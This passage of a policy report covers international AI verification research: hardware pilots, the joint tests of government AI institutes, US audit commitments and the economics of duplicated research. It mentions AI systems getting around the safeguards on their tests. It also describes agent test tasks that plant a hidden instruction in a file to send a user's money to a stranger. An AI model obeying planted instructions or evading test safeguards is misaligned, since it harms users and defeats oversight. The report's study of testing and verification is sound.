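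Two pilots aim to advance the technical methods. This report relies solely on their builders' account of them, in Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo, a hardware engineering company, is building a recomputation system on one rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. Network taps record the traffic, and the DiFR method compares the recorded answers with those from a rerun. The company is also working on power analysis and on ways to prove that a computer's memory has been wiped.

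The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed of H100 servers inside a research cluster, where a red team tries to defeat the verification methods. A government pays for the red team, which has technical authority over the test plan and publishes its results, including negative ones. Outsiders therefore have more reason to believe the results than if Lucid tested its own equipment.

Amodo says both projects are under way but reports no measurements from either. The most useful figures would be how often each method catches a swapped model or an undeclared job, how often it raises a false alarm, and how long the red team needs to get past it. Tests on a single rack can measure all three, but they can't show whether inspectors could secure a building with 100,000 chips and thousands of cables.

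## Who does verification research now, and how do governments divide it?

Governments' verification research is mostly model testing. Small companies such as Amodo and Lucid Computing make most of the equipment that could show whether a data centre is running the tested model. Governments don't seem to have planned this split. A government benefits from testing models even if no other country cooperates, but a tap on a rival's cables is useful only once the rival has agreed to it.

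The table covers the ten members of the international network through which government AI institutes cooperate. Its entries on joint tests mostly follow *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which is based on published records of what each member did. A dash means that no public programme is known, though there may be classified work.

| Member | Behavioural tests | Other verification methods |
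|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AISI tests models before release, studies audits and co-led a joint test of AI agents | ARIA funds mathematical proofs; AISI took part in OpenMined's trial of confidential inspection |
| United States | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation writes guidance on testing; security agencies are building a classified test of hacking ability | The defence research agency DARPA has funded zero-knowledge proofs and work on mathematical guarantees for AI |
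| European Union | The AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, ran tests in the exercise on agents | — |
| Singapore | Co-led the exercise on agents and ran its tests on fraud and data leaks | — |
| France | Supplied test tasks and ran its own variations | — |
| South Korea | Ran its own variations | — |
| Australia | Ran independent tests in two joint exercises | — |
| Japan | Took part in the exercise on agents | — |
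| Canada | Translated tasks, marked answers and analysed results | — |
| Kenya | Wrote new fraud tasks, translated and marked answers | — |

All ten members work on behavioural tests. Only the United Kingdom and the United States have known public programmes on mathematical or cryptographic proof, and Anthropic and Solberg, rather than a government, produced the latest proof systems for large models. Governments do almost no work on monitoring data centres. One of the few exceptions is government funding for the red team at Lucid's testbed.

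China is not a member. It has an association of universities and laboratories in place of a single national institute.

### How much money and how many people

According to Tom Milton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (2026), the world had spent less than £15 million, and possibly only £5–10 million, on technical verification research meant for international coordination by August 2026. Milton counted about 15 full-time engineers and fewer than a dozen projects, of which fewer than three had more than five full-time staff.

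Milton runs Amodo, which would gain if governments funded this work, and openly describes the article as "talking our own book". Milton has a reason to count narrowly, because a new investment looks better if the field looks empty. The estimate apparently leaves out ARIA's mathematical proofs and the attestation technology that NVIDIA sells to cloud customers. It also predates the proof systems that appeared in November.

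The numbers are at least consistent with each other. If an engineer costs £200,000 a year including equipment, 15 of them cost £3 million a year. A field that grew to that size over several years could easily have spent £5–15 million. Even if the true total were five times Milton's upper figure, it would be £75 million, not much more than the £59 million that ARIA has for Safeguarded AI alone.

Behavioural testing employs far more people. The report on a single joint test of AI agents lists 70 contributors, more than four times Milton's count of verification engineers, though most of the contributors presumably had other work as well.

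Figures for whole institutes are patchy. *AI Safety Institute Landscape*, an unsigned overview, lists C$50 million over five years for Canada's institute and more than 30 staff for South Korea's. Its figures may be unreliable, because it puts the Korean institute's budget at 10–20 million won a year, too little to pay one engineer. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the UK also has an £11 million fund for new assurance technology, but the fund covers assurance in general.

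Milton wants AISI to set up a verification team. The team would start by reviewing existing pilots, including Amodo's, and testing whether the equipment can detect training disguised as inference. It would then give grants to outside groups and run joint experiments with other governments. Milton thinks even a £10 million project would put Britain in the lead.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri agree that verification is underdeveloped and suggest that AISI research one or more neglected topics of this kind with ARIA. But they don't want AISI to become a research funder, because its technical staff are its most important asset and it could easily overstretch them. The two proposals are compatible if AISI does the reviewing and another agency gives out the grants. That arrangement would also be better because Amodo could apply for money without its reviewer having a stake in the project's success.

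### From safety institutes to measurement science

The ten members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Shortly before its first meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposed that the network choose topics that were urgent, suited the institutes' skills and would benefit from collaboration. One of its suggestions was common standards for safety frameworks, the documents in which AI companies explain how they will handle dangerous abilities.

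The network has since narrowed its focus. At a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a return to the science of measurement and announces that the UK will coordinate the network.

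The United States describes the work as serving a more national purpose. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the US Center takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will continue to advocate for American interests. The members can still agree on how to calculate a margin of error, but the American aims would make it harder for the network to verify anything about China, which would have good reason to doubt its neutrality.

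### What the joint tests did

The network has published three joint tests. The United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore led the first, a pilot in 2024. The second, published in June 2025, examined how models behave in different languages. Members marked and analysed answers in languages they knew. The third, in July 2025, covered agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. The United States did not take part in the third test.

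Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe the third exercise in detail. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on cybersecurity. (The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists Japan as a leader too.)

Singapore's strand had 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks, and three kinds of situation:

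- The user asks for something harmful, such as another person's chat history. A safe agent refuses.
- The user asks for something harmless, but a file that the agent reads contains a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. A safe agent ignores the instruction and finishes the task.
- The user asks for something harmless that could go wrong. For instance, the agent has to post some messages from a file, and one of them contains a password. A safe agent leaves the password out or asks the user what to do.

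The members translated the tasks from English into eight other languages. Singapore then ran them on two unnamed models. The agents' tools were simulated, so no real money or data was at risk. Two other language models graded each run, and then people who knew the language did the same.

The exercise produced two main numbers. The pass rate is the share of tasks on which the human markers judged that the agent had behaved safely. The discrepancy rate is the share on which a human and a model marker disagreed about whether the agent had passed.

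An agent fails if it refuses a harmless task or if it sends the money to the stranger. A low pass rate can therefore mean that an agent is dangerous or merely that it is too cautious to be useful, so a government that wants to know about danger has to look at each kind of failure separately.

The discrepancy rate may be too low because the human markers could see the models' marks, and people who see someone else's answer first tend to agree with it more often. To test how reliable automated marking is, some of the human markers should work without seeing the models' marks.

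Even so, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues report that the automated markers were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. One likely reason is that one of the two marking models officially supports only English. A government that relies on another country's automated tests may therefore get its least reliable results in the languages its own citizens speak.

Seah and colleagues emphasise that the exercise was meant to improve testing methods more than to produce scores. That was sensible in 2025, when few people had experience of testing agents, but it means the exercise provides little evidence about how members would settle a disagreement over whether a particular model had passed.

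### Who ran the models

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues found that in all three exercises, the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. The other members had different roles. Australia ran independent tests in both later exercises. In the exercise on agents, France, South Korea and the EU AI Office also ran tests or variations of their own.

No record shows Canada or Kenya running a model in any exercise. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks and the tools for them, but Singapore ran them, and the exercise's existing methods determined the scores. Canada is rich, so money alone doesn't explain the difference. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues caution that Canada, and possibly Kenya, may have chosen to specialise, and that the reports may leave out some of what the smaller participants did.

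A government can contribute to a result without being able to check it, and that difference matters for verification. Kenya knows what its fraud tasks contain, but nothing in the published record lets it confirm that the model received them unchanged or that the scores are right. Australia could compare its own runs with the lead institute's. Kenya's position may be good enough among friendly governments, but a rival would be unlikely to accept it.

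Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues recommend that every participant receive direct access to the models, lead at least one part of an exercise, and be free to publish its results. Direct access seems the most valuable of these for a government that wants to check the other participants' work. The government wouldn't have to repeat every task, because rerunning a random sample would be enough to catch widespread errors.

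### Does the network assign research?

In February 2026 the members published eight points on which they agreed and five questions that they considered open. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists both. Most of the points of agreement are general, for example that evaluators should state the purpose of a test and report their uncertainty. The open questions are more interesting:

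1. Should every test rest on a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm?
2. What should evaluators do first when time and money are short?
3. Which information should they share, and which should they keep back?
4. How flexible should a standard report be?
5. How should they test a whole AI system instead of just the model?

By July, members had written about three of these questions, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). France wrote about the second, Canada the third and Singapore the fifth. France advised evaluators to work out which decision a test will inform, then start with quick tests to see whether a longer one is worthwhile. Canada argued for being open about purpose and methods but withholding dangerous material, such as test questions about biological weapons and ways to get round a model's safeguards.

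This is the closest the network has come to dividing up research, but each member wrote only a short article, which is much less than taking responsibility for a research programme whose results the others will use. The members split the work by language and expertise during a joint test, but each seems to decide for itself what to study between tests.

The members also share tools. Several national institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, AISI's free software for running tests. AISI built a useful tool without a committee assigning Britain the task, and other institutes adopted it. Much of the division of labour will probably continue to develop this way. The drawback is that an error in Inspect could affect several governments' results at once.

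The network's first best-practice document came out on 24 July 2026, according to the Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). The document is for outside evaluators who use ready-made, automatically marked tests. It doesn't cover attempts to break a model's safeguards or tests of agents, even though the network had completed a joint test of agents a year earlier. AISI expects future guidance to pay particular attention to agents.

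NAAIMES does touch on the problem in the running example, warning that different companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities and telling evaluators to record the model's version and provider. A version name helps an honest evaluator repeat a test, but it wouldn't help another government catch a company that had swapped the weights and kept the name. A commitment to the weights would help with that, and the network could add one to its guidance without any new hardware.

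So the network's members mainly compare methods and results. This is useful because governments that measure in different ways will misunderstand each other's results. But the network's published work is about how to test a model, and it doesn't cover the other methods that the example needs.

### Britain's access to American models

The oldest agreement in this field is a memorandum that the British and American governments signed in April 2024. Their institutes agreed to develop tests together, run a joint test on a publicly available model and explore exchanging staff. Later that year they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

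The memorandum couldn't guarantee access to anyone's models. AISI has no legal power to demand it, so it depends on the goodwill of American companies and the American government. Its dependence on the government became clear in September 2026, when, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount, news broke that the White House had asked the leading companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI got its access back after 17 days.

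Seventeen days can matter when advanced models come out only weeks apart. AISI had also been in an unusually strong position, since Milton notes that it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing. If AISI can lose its access suddenly, other institutes can hardly plan their research around seeing American models before release.

The United States is building a testing system that allies may not be able to check. Under a presidential order of June 2026, security agencies must develop a classified way to measure models' hacking abilities. A model above a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks its developer for access up to 30 days before the first release to selected partners.

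The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standards and decides which models meet them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the agency could catch a mistake. It proposes giving the job of assessing the standards to research centres that the US government already funds and that don't depend on AI companies for money. These centres have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, so the tests could stay secret.

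That would solve the problem for the United States, but an ally would still see only a verdict, without the test or the threshold behind it. Britain would have to trust the verdict or retest the model itself, which requires the access it briefly lost.

### The American accord on audits

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a two-page accord. The six were Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

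1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether they hack into systems they shouldn't.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved.

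The accord creates no new legal duties. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it and that Trump called it "morally binding". The Straits Times reports in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) that Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools.

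The accord contained no dates either. A government task force on AI, which adopted its charter in October according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, met the companies and agreed some with them in early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

| Each company has agreed to | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
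| Appoint an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent board committee review compliance | End of January 2027 |

The companies must hire their auditors a month before they need minimum standards for the auditors to check, which is a slightly odd order. Early auditors could help shape the standards, but they would then be judging rules they had helped write. Stan also points out that there is no deadline for finishing an audit.

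Still, the accord goes further than a company's promise to test its own models, because an auditor inside the company can see more than an outside tester. Whether the audit counts as verification depends on how independent the auditor is. The company chooses the auditor and presumably pays for the audit, so an auditor who reports embarrassing findings may lose the company's business.

Financial auditing has the same weakness, but the law partly compensates with penalties and professional rules. The accord has no such penalties or rules yet. The audits also won't help other governments much unless those governments can read the reports and have some reason to believe the auditor. Otherwise, six American companies could do everything on the list by January and officials in Brussels or Beijing would be no better informed.

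### The Call for Control

A week before the accord, a group of mostly smaller countries asked for something more ambitious in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the call on 21 September. It refers to recent cases in which AI systems got around the safeguards on their tests.

The call launched with 22 leaders from 20 countries, including Denmark, Estonia and the Netherlands, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), a Finnish-language press release from the President of the Republic of Finland. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 21 countries and the European Commission supported it by the next day. The leaders want mandatory testing of the most advanced models and ask states to consider an international body to enable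 verification.

Two days after the launch, the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Kratsios later attended the meeting where the companies accepted their audit deadlines. The American government evidently prefers company auditors to an international body, at least for now.

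The US position is a serious obstacle to the body proposed in the call. The United States has most of the leading AI companies, and neither Finland nor Norway can give inspectors access to an American data centre. The United States and China are also developing a narrow agreement on AI incidents, separately from the call.

Several of the supporters have data centres on their own territory, and they could still start by letting each other inspect one, with a volunteer company and a model whose weights are already public. The European Commission could contribute its experience of testing models. The trial would provide the missing measurements from a working site and show how much access inspectors need.

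It would also show a future international body what it could promise. The body could run behavioural tests almost immediately, using the network's guidance and AISI's software. But finding out which model a data centre was running would depend on a handful of prototypes and, if Milton's count is roughly right, about 15 engineers.

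## When is duplicated research a waste, and when is it needed?

If Milton is right that only about 15 engineers in the world work full-time on verification between governments, it seems wasteful for two of them to do the same job. Whether it is depends on why the second engineer is doing it, because "duplication" can mean four different things:

- *Accidental repetition.* Two institutes each spend six months measuring how rounding differs between the same two chips, because neither knew about the other's work.
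- *Parallel approaches.* One team tries to detect a swapped model with network taps, while another uses signed reports from the chips.
- *Replication.* A second laboratory repeats the DiFR experiments, which compared recorded answers with reruns, to see whether it gets the same detection rates.
- *Separate instruments.* A government builds its own tap because it can't be sure that a rival's tap is honest, however well it performs in a demonstration.

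Accidental repetition wastes some money, but not all of it if both institutes publish, because two matching measurements are more reliable than one. A shared register of projects would prevent much of it at little cost. Parallel approaches, replication and separate instruments can all be worth paying for, but for different reasons.

### Backing several approaches at once

Economists worked out much of the case for parallel approaches during the Cold War, when the US Air Force had to choose between untried weapons designs. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) recommended starting competing projects in the early, cheap stages of development. This made most sense when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, didn't know which design was best, and could build prototypes for a small part of the total cost.

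*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) works through an example from Nelson (1961). An air force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40 per cent chance of being a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. A poor design takes another $100 million and 50 months.

| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
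| Two at once | $88 million | 51 months |
| Three at once | $91 million | 46 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80 million | 66 months |

Building two prototypes is cheaper and faster than building one. The second prototype costs $10 million but lowers the chance of having no good design from 60 to 36 per cent, which saves $12 million on average. If each month of delay costs $1 million, building three at once is the best of the parallel plans.

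Scherer added the last row to object that Nelson hadn't considered trying designs one at a time. That plan costs the least of those in the table but takes the longest, so an air force would work on designs in parallel mainly to save time. Governments that want verification tools before the next jump in AI abilities probably have the same reason to do research in parallel.

It can also be hard to tell early which approach will work best. The American atomic bomb project began with five ways of producing the material for a bomb, and which ones looked most promising changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were among the favourites in December 1941, but the project cancelled its centrifuge plant less than a year later.

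Nelson's calculation assumes that the designs succeed or fail independently. Suppose four teams try four verification methods, each with a 30 per cent chance of success. If the outcomes are independent, all four fail with probability 0.7^4, or 24 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 76 per cent. But suppose all four methods depend on keeping a chip's secret key safe, and that this alone decides whether they work. The teams then succeed or fail together, so a government that funds all four has the same 30 per cent chance of success as if it had funded one.

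### Why researchers crowd together

Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) agree with Nelson that "parallelism need not imply waste", but their model in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* shows why rivals tend to choose projects that are too similar.

Suppose two laboratories compete for a £100 million prize, which is also what the invention is worth to society. Each has a 30 per cent chance of success, and if both succeed, each is equally likely to win. If their outcomes always match, the chance that society gets the invention is 30 per cent. If one laboratory switches to an independent method, the chance rises to 51 per cent. The switch is worth £21 million to society but only £10.5 million to the laboratory that makes it, because its rival gets the other half. If switching costs £15 million, the laboratory won't do it, even though society would gain.

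The model assumes that the winner takes all and that society benefits only from the best result. Neither assumption fits verification very well. Governments aren't competing for a patent, although they too crowd into the same research, in their case testing models' behaviour. A second method that works would also be valuable, because Amodo and others want to layer several methods so that a cheat has to defeat them all. Scherer notes that the case for parallel work is stronger when additional successes are useful.

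Dasgupta and Maskin make an exception for cases where one large project is so much more productive than several small ones that the gain outweighs the benefit of diversity. In those cases, they say, society should fund only the large project.

The philosopher Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asks how a scientific community should divide its people between two methods when everyone agrees that one is more promising. If *n* people work on a method, its chance of success in one version of the model is

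*p*(1 − *e*^(−*kn*))

Here *p* is the chance of success with unlimited staff, and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. Kitcher assumes that at most one of the methods can work, so the community can add the two chances together. With *N* people in total, the best number to put on the more promising method is

*n* = *N*/2 + ln(*p*₁/*p*₂)/(2*k*)

For example, if there are 15 engineers and two methods, with *p*₁ = 60 per cent, *p*₂ = 30 per cent and *k* = 0.2, the formula assigns about nine engineers to the better method and six to the other. The chance of success is then 71 per cent, compared with 57 per cent if all 15 choose the better method. With only three engineers, the formula assigns all of them to the better method.

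Kitcher also found that ambition can help. Scientists who want a prize may join the less crowded method because they would share the prize with fewer colleagues. In this example, prize-seekers would split twelve to three between the methods, with a 68 per cent chance of success. That is better than if everyone chose the same method, but it still puts more scientists on the crowded method than the ideal split would. This fits Dasgupta and Maskin's result.

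In practice, nobody knows these probabilities beforehand. The University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor* describes later models in which scientists learn how good an approach is only by exploring it. Kitcher's assumption that everyone can recognise a correct answer is a bigger problem for verification. If a network tap raises no alarm, either nobody cheated or the tap missed the cheating, and the lack of an alarm doesn't show which. Someone therefore has to test the method again, preferably someone who didn't invent it.

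### When a second check adds little

Suppose two reviewers each miss a certain flaw 20 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If all their misses come from a faulty tool they share, both miss it 20 per cent of the time, and the second reviewer never catches the flaw when the first has missed it.

Working separately isn't enough to make mistakes independent. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes an experiment in which 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The instructors told them not to discuss it with each other. Every program was right more than 99 per cent of the time in a million random tests, but in 1,255 of those tests two or more programs failed together.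 Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, more than one student remembered that three points are in a straight line when the angle between them is zero, but forgot that this is also true at 180 degrees. The students had found the same part of the problem difficult and made the same mistake without copying each other.

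In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. In a million tests, two or more of their 48 programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. They traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the instructions. Even so, having three programs vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Checks that are not fully independent can still be very useful, but multiplying their individual failure rates would overstate their combined reliability.

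The same problem affects governments that use AI models to mark tests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related. If *m* judges have an average correlation *r* between their errors, they are worth roughly

*m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel or better.

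If the two reviewers' errors in the earlier example were this strongly correlated, both would miss the flaw about 10 per cent of the time. The second reviewer would halve the risk instead of cutting it to a fifth.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes, so newer models may be worse at catching each other's errors. A government that wants an independent check on an AI marker should therefore have people mark a sample, instead of just adding a model from another company.

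### Sharing software without sharing every error

Sharing AISI's test software, Inspect, makes sense because ten separate packages would cost far more and their results would be harder to compare. But if a bug in Inspect marks some failures as passes, the institutes' results will agree and wrongly appear to confirm each other.

The institutes could keep the shared software and ask one or two members to rewrite a few important tests from scratch. Those members should work from a description of the property being tested, without seeing the original code. Ideally, they should also write their own definition of the property, because Ron and colleagues' programs shared errors that came from the instructions.

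MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Singapore's AI Safety Institute recently evaluated Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite separately, each with its own prompts. AVERI used unpublished prompts from an existing set of safety tests, while Singapore's institute looked for harmful content in a Singaporean context. A poor choice of prompts by one institute need not affect the other's results. AVERI ran its test in a secure enclave at Google. If Singapore's institute did too, a flaw in the enclave could have affected both evaluations.

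*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) is a policy brief from Oxford about how AISI and the EU AI Office could divide their work. It advises them to coordinate verification research to avoid "unnecessary duplication", but recommends that they duplicate each other's interpretations where evaluation methods are uncertain. Interpretation takes less work to duplicate than testing, because the second team can read existing transcripts.

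The disagreement between AISI and Anthropic over why newer models had behaved better in cyber tests illustrates the benefit of duplicated research. Anyone who had read only one interpretation might not have known that the cause was in dispute. The two teams should write down their conclusions before they see each other's.

### Telling useful repetition from waste

Before a government pays for a second effort, someone should be able to name a way the first could fail that would not also make the second fail. The government should then compare the cost of the second effort with the harm the failure would cause. If nobody can name such a failure, the money is probably better spent elsewhere.

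| Proposed second effort | Failure it would not share | Worth doing? |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps alongside chip attestation | A backdoor in the chips | Yes, at least up to a working prototype |
| Another program that computes commitments to weights | A bug in the first program | Yes, because such programs are short |
| Rerunning another institute's tests with the same software | Mistakes or dishonesty in running them, but not bugs in the software | Yes, for a random sample |
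| A complete replacement for Inspect | Bugs in Inspect | Probably not, since rewriting a few tests is much cheaper |
| A third set of measurements of the same chips | Almost none, if the first two agree | No |

The rule also covers separate instruments, where the risk is that the other side built its device to deceive. That side can't rule this out by repeating its own test, because a government that would rig a tap could also rig the test. Inspectors in nuclear arms control have had the same problem with radiation detectors.

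The number of separate instruments should depend on how many parties distrust each other, not on how many governments take part. Britain and Australia could perhaps share a tap, but neither the United States nor China could rely on one that the other had built alone. The two countries could still publish a common design and each build or check their own copy. This would save most of the design work, though a flaw in the design would affect both copies.

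### The shortage of specialists

The best argument against duplicating research is that the field has too few people, so engineers who repeat someone else's work leave other problems unstudied. A government can approve more funding within a year, but it can't produce experienced hardware security engineers that quickly.

Dividing researchers into separate teams can still be worthwhile if small teams are productive. Suppose one large team has a 30 per cent chance of success. Four small independent teams would be more likely to produce at least one success if each had more than about an 8.5 per cent chance.

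However, some work may need a minimum number of people before it makes much progress. Kitcher's second version of the model covers this case. If each method needs all 15 engineers to reach its full promise, putting everyone on the better method gives a 60 per cent chance of success. Splitting them nine and six, which was the best choice before, lowers the chance to 49 per cent. Dasgupta and Maskin's exception for large projects also applies in this case.

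Verification probably includes both kinds of work. A handful of people can build a pilot on one rack, so governments can reasonably support several pilots with different methods. Making a chip that withstands attack by a hostile state will probably need a much larger team. Governments should concentrate their specialists on that work after the pilots have shown which approach is most promising, even though trying approaches in turn takes longer.

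The shortage of verification specialists is a weaker argument against replication, because checking a result usually takes less work than producing it. AI can reduce the work further by writing the second version of a program, although the two versions may share errors if AI wrote both. Non-specialists can also do some of the checking, such as rerunning a sample of tests or marking transcripts.

Avoiding duplication takes staff time too. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that institutions shouldn't cooperate on a piece of work if doing so would take too many resources and offer the other side little. For example, if two engineers would need a week to agree on who will run a three-day test, it would take less time for each of them to run it.

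## How can governments decide what to do together, split or do alone?

Governments that want to divide up years of research need a general rule for doing so. The closest thing to one is the March 2025 Oxford brief on AISI and the EU AI Office, in which Thurnherr and colleagues distinguish four levels of engagement. The last column of the table shows what they list at each level for research on verification methods.

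| Level | What the institutions do | When it fits | For verification research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | Work on one problem as a joint team | Minimal sensitivity, urgency, a problem too big for one institution, or systems that must fit together closely | Develop methods jointly |
| Coordination | Adjust their separate work so that it fits together | Low sensitivity and security risk, and skills that complement each other | Coordinate research agendas to avoid unnecessary duplication |
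| Communication | Exchange information without expecting the other side to change its plans | Minimal sensitivity, and both sides gain from shared evidence | Share research and privacy-preserving tools |
| Separation | Work alone | Sensitive or proprietary information, too little benefit for the effort, or different priorities | Study sensitive security issues individually |

Suppose Britain and the EU both want to study network taps. If they collaborate, a joint team builds one tap. If they coordinate, Britain might build a tap for traffic leaving a data centre while the EU builds one for the cables between chips, with both using the same hash format. If they only communicate, each builds what it likes and sends the other its results. If they separate, neither learns what the other has found.

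### What the brief leaves open

Verification research is one of 15 activities in the brief's table, and the rest of the brief doesn't discuss it. Fourteen of the 15 activities have an entry at every level, so the table shows what governments could do at each level but doesn't help them choose one. (Thurnherr and colleagues meant to give an overview, and their main recommendation is that others work out the details.)

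The conditions for each level are a poor guide to choosing between them for verification. Thurnherr and colleagues name low sensitivity as a condition for collaboration, coordination and communication. A government that followed this strictly would study anything sensitive alone, including much of the work that governments most need to divide.

For example, two governments may both want to find ways to defeat the same tap. The findings are sensitive because they would help someone cheat. Suppose the tap has eight parts worth attacking and each government has time for four. If each picks four at random without telling the other, on average they will both attack two of the same parts and leave two untouched. They could cover all eight by exchanging lists of the parts they plan to attack, without revealing how any attack works.

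The conditions can also conflict. Finding hidden data centres is urgent and too big a job for most governments, which favours collaboration, but it depends on intelligence secrets, which favours separation. The brief has no rule for deciding which condition should take priority.

Thurnherr and colleagues note that when a sensitive evaluation is unsuitable for coordination, institutions can still align their work on its less sensitive parts. Recent agreements between governments go further. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two countries will share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. They will also work on common standards and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Under the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial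 Intelligence* (2026), Britain and Norway plan to share cybersecurity-related testing practice through their national cyber agencies.

In these agreements, sensitivity affects who takes part and which channel they use more than it affects whether governments cooperate. But neither text mentions verification research or specifies which country will do which work.

### Whether the work needs another country

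Some work may not need international cooperation in the first place. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, identify four reasons for governments to act together:

- Harm can cross borders.
- Companies can move to countries with weaker rules.
- Some countries have much less capacity to govern AI than others.
- Different countries' systems may need to work together.

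Dennis and colleagues applied these factors to nine policy areas. They found strong benefits from international work on model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management, oversight of companies that provide computing power, and tracing where content came from. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, the origin of training data, the distribution of chips, and reducing bias. The Centre for Future Generations' *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?* concludes that governments should handle these last four areas nationally or with less international involvement.

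At least three of the four reasons for working together apply to verification between governments. A model that escapes an agreement can do harm abroad, few countries have the necessary engineers, and a proof is useless to a government whose software can't read it. But the ranking applies to policies, and research can rank differently. A country can decide alone who may buy its chips, but other governments have to be convinced by a method for checking where those chips are before they can rely on it.

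### Four questions for each piece of work

In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) compare government institutes, contractors, independent groups and AI companies as developers of tests for AI models. They first ask who has the skills, money, model access and security clearance a test requires. Among those who do, they ask who would be quickest and who has no conflict of interest. If someone with a conflict would do the job best, they ask whether the government could tell if the test didn't work.

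Two of their examples concern biological weapons but lead to different answers. One test checks whether a model will give detailed instructions for advanced weapons. It may require classified information and deep access to the model, so they would have a government institute develop it. The other measures how much a model helps people who are working from published information. It requires expert biologists but probably no secrets, so they would fund several independent groups to develop such tests, and perhaps require AI companies to develop some that the government can check.

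"Biological risk" is therefore too broad a category to assign to anyone, and the same is true of "verification". Governments could divide a topic into smaller pieces and then ask four questions about each:

1. *Would a leak do harm?* Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, suggests asking whether the information is a company's property, and whether it could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security. If the answer to either is clearly yes, the work should stay with one government or a few trusted partners.
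2. *Does everyone need the same version?* If so, the governments should write it together.
3. *Are the necessary skills scarce?* If so, a country that has them should lead, and the others should spend their time on something else.
4. *Will others doubt the result until someone independent has checked it?* If so, a team in another country should agree to do the checking before the work begins.

A piece of work can raise more than one of these concerns. If a leak would do harm and the result also needs an independent check, the small group that does the work should include someone from a second government.

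### A worked example

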